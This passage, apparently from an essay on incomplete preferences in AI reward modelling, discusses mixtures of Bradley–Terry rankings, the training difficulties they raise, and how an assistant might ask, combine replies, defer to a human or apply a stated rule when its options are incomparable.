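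The extra rankings need many more parameters. For 50 options, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model has 49 free scores, whereas a mixture of five has 245, plus nine parameters for the weights and the random picks. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. Some fits to language models came close to five rankings, so their individual rankings are less reliable than the improvement in prediction.

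### Less guidance for training

Reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximize, but a set of utility functions ranks one reply above another only when all the functions agree. If the functions were unrelated, two of them would agree on half of all pairs of replies, three on a quarter and five on about 6%. The functions in a real set probably agree more often, since correct arithmetic is better under almost any weighting of criteria. The learned functions also have no fixed scale, so they don't measure how large an improvement is.

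Developers could train only on the pairs where all the functions agree. For our three replies, that leaves just A+ over A, as deletion would. But a system that keeps the functions can later recognize B as a serious alternative to A+, while one trained after deletion has no record that anyone compared them.

### Acting without a verdict

In the 2025 paper by Benavoli and colleagues, a robot facing incomparable actions remains undecided and does nothing. A chatbot usually has to reply, but it can give a reply other than A+ or B.

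The model could ask the user whether she would like to go through the numbers or think about what work suits her. Suppose half the users score replies by $u_1$ and half by $u_2$, and that points are comparable across the two functions. Sending everyone A+ gives an average of 6.0, and sending each user the reply that user scores higher gives 6.7. Asking is worthwhile if the extra question lowers the user's score by less than 0.7 points. A user who has no settled weighting, like our rater, may not be able to answer the question.

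The system could also combine the two replies. A reply with the calculations in A+ and the help in B might score 9 for financial advice and 8 for reflection, for utilities of 8.7 and 8.3. It would beat A+ and B under both functions unless the extra length lowered its utility by 1.5 points or more. Text replies can often be combined, but an assistant can't both grant and refuse a refund.

Benavoli and colleagues illustrate deferral with an online shop's assistant that can refund a customer, refuse, or ask for the product back. The results differ in money and in whether they follow company policy. If the assistant can't rank these actions, it can hand the case to an employee. Benavoli and colleagues expect a system with several utilities to defer more often, because several functions are harder to estimate than one. An assistant that defers too often saves the employee little work. Benavoli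 and colleagues also show that when each message carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of someone's utilities never defers to her, even if she is rational.

When none of this is practical, the system can discard the dominated options and choose among the rest by a stated rule. Here it would drop A, because A+ is better. It could then pick the shorter of A+ and B, or pick at random so that users who ask again see different approaches. Benavoli and colleagues note that two-stage procedures like this explain a variety of human choices.

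The developers still have to decide which replies the first stage keeps. Neither A+ nor B dominates reply C from earlier, but C is not the best reply under any weighting. They can keep C so that a compromise is available, or drop it if the user probably has one weighting or the other.

A system that makes a series of choices should also remember the options it has turned down, as Thornley's policy requires. It should log that it used a rule to pick the reply. If it instead logs A+ as preferred to B, the next training set will contain a preference that nobody expressed.
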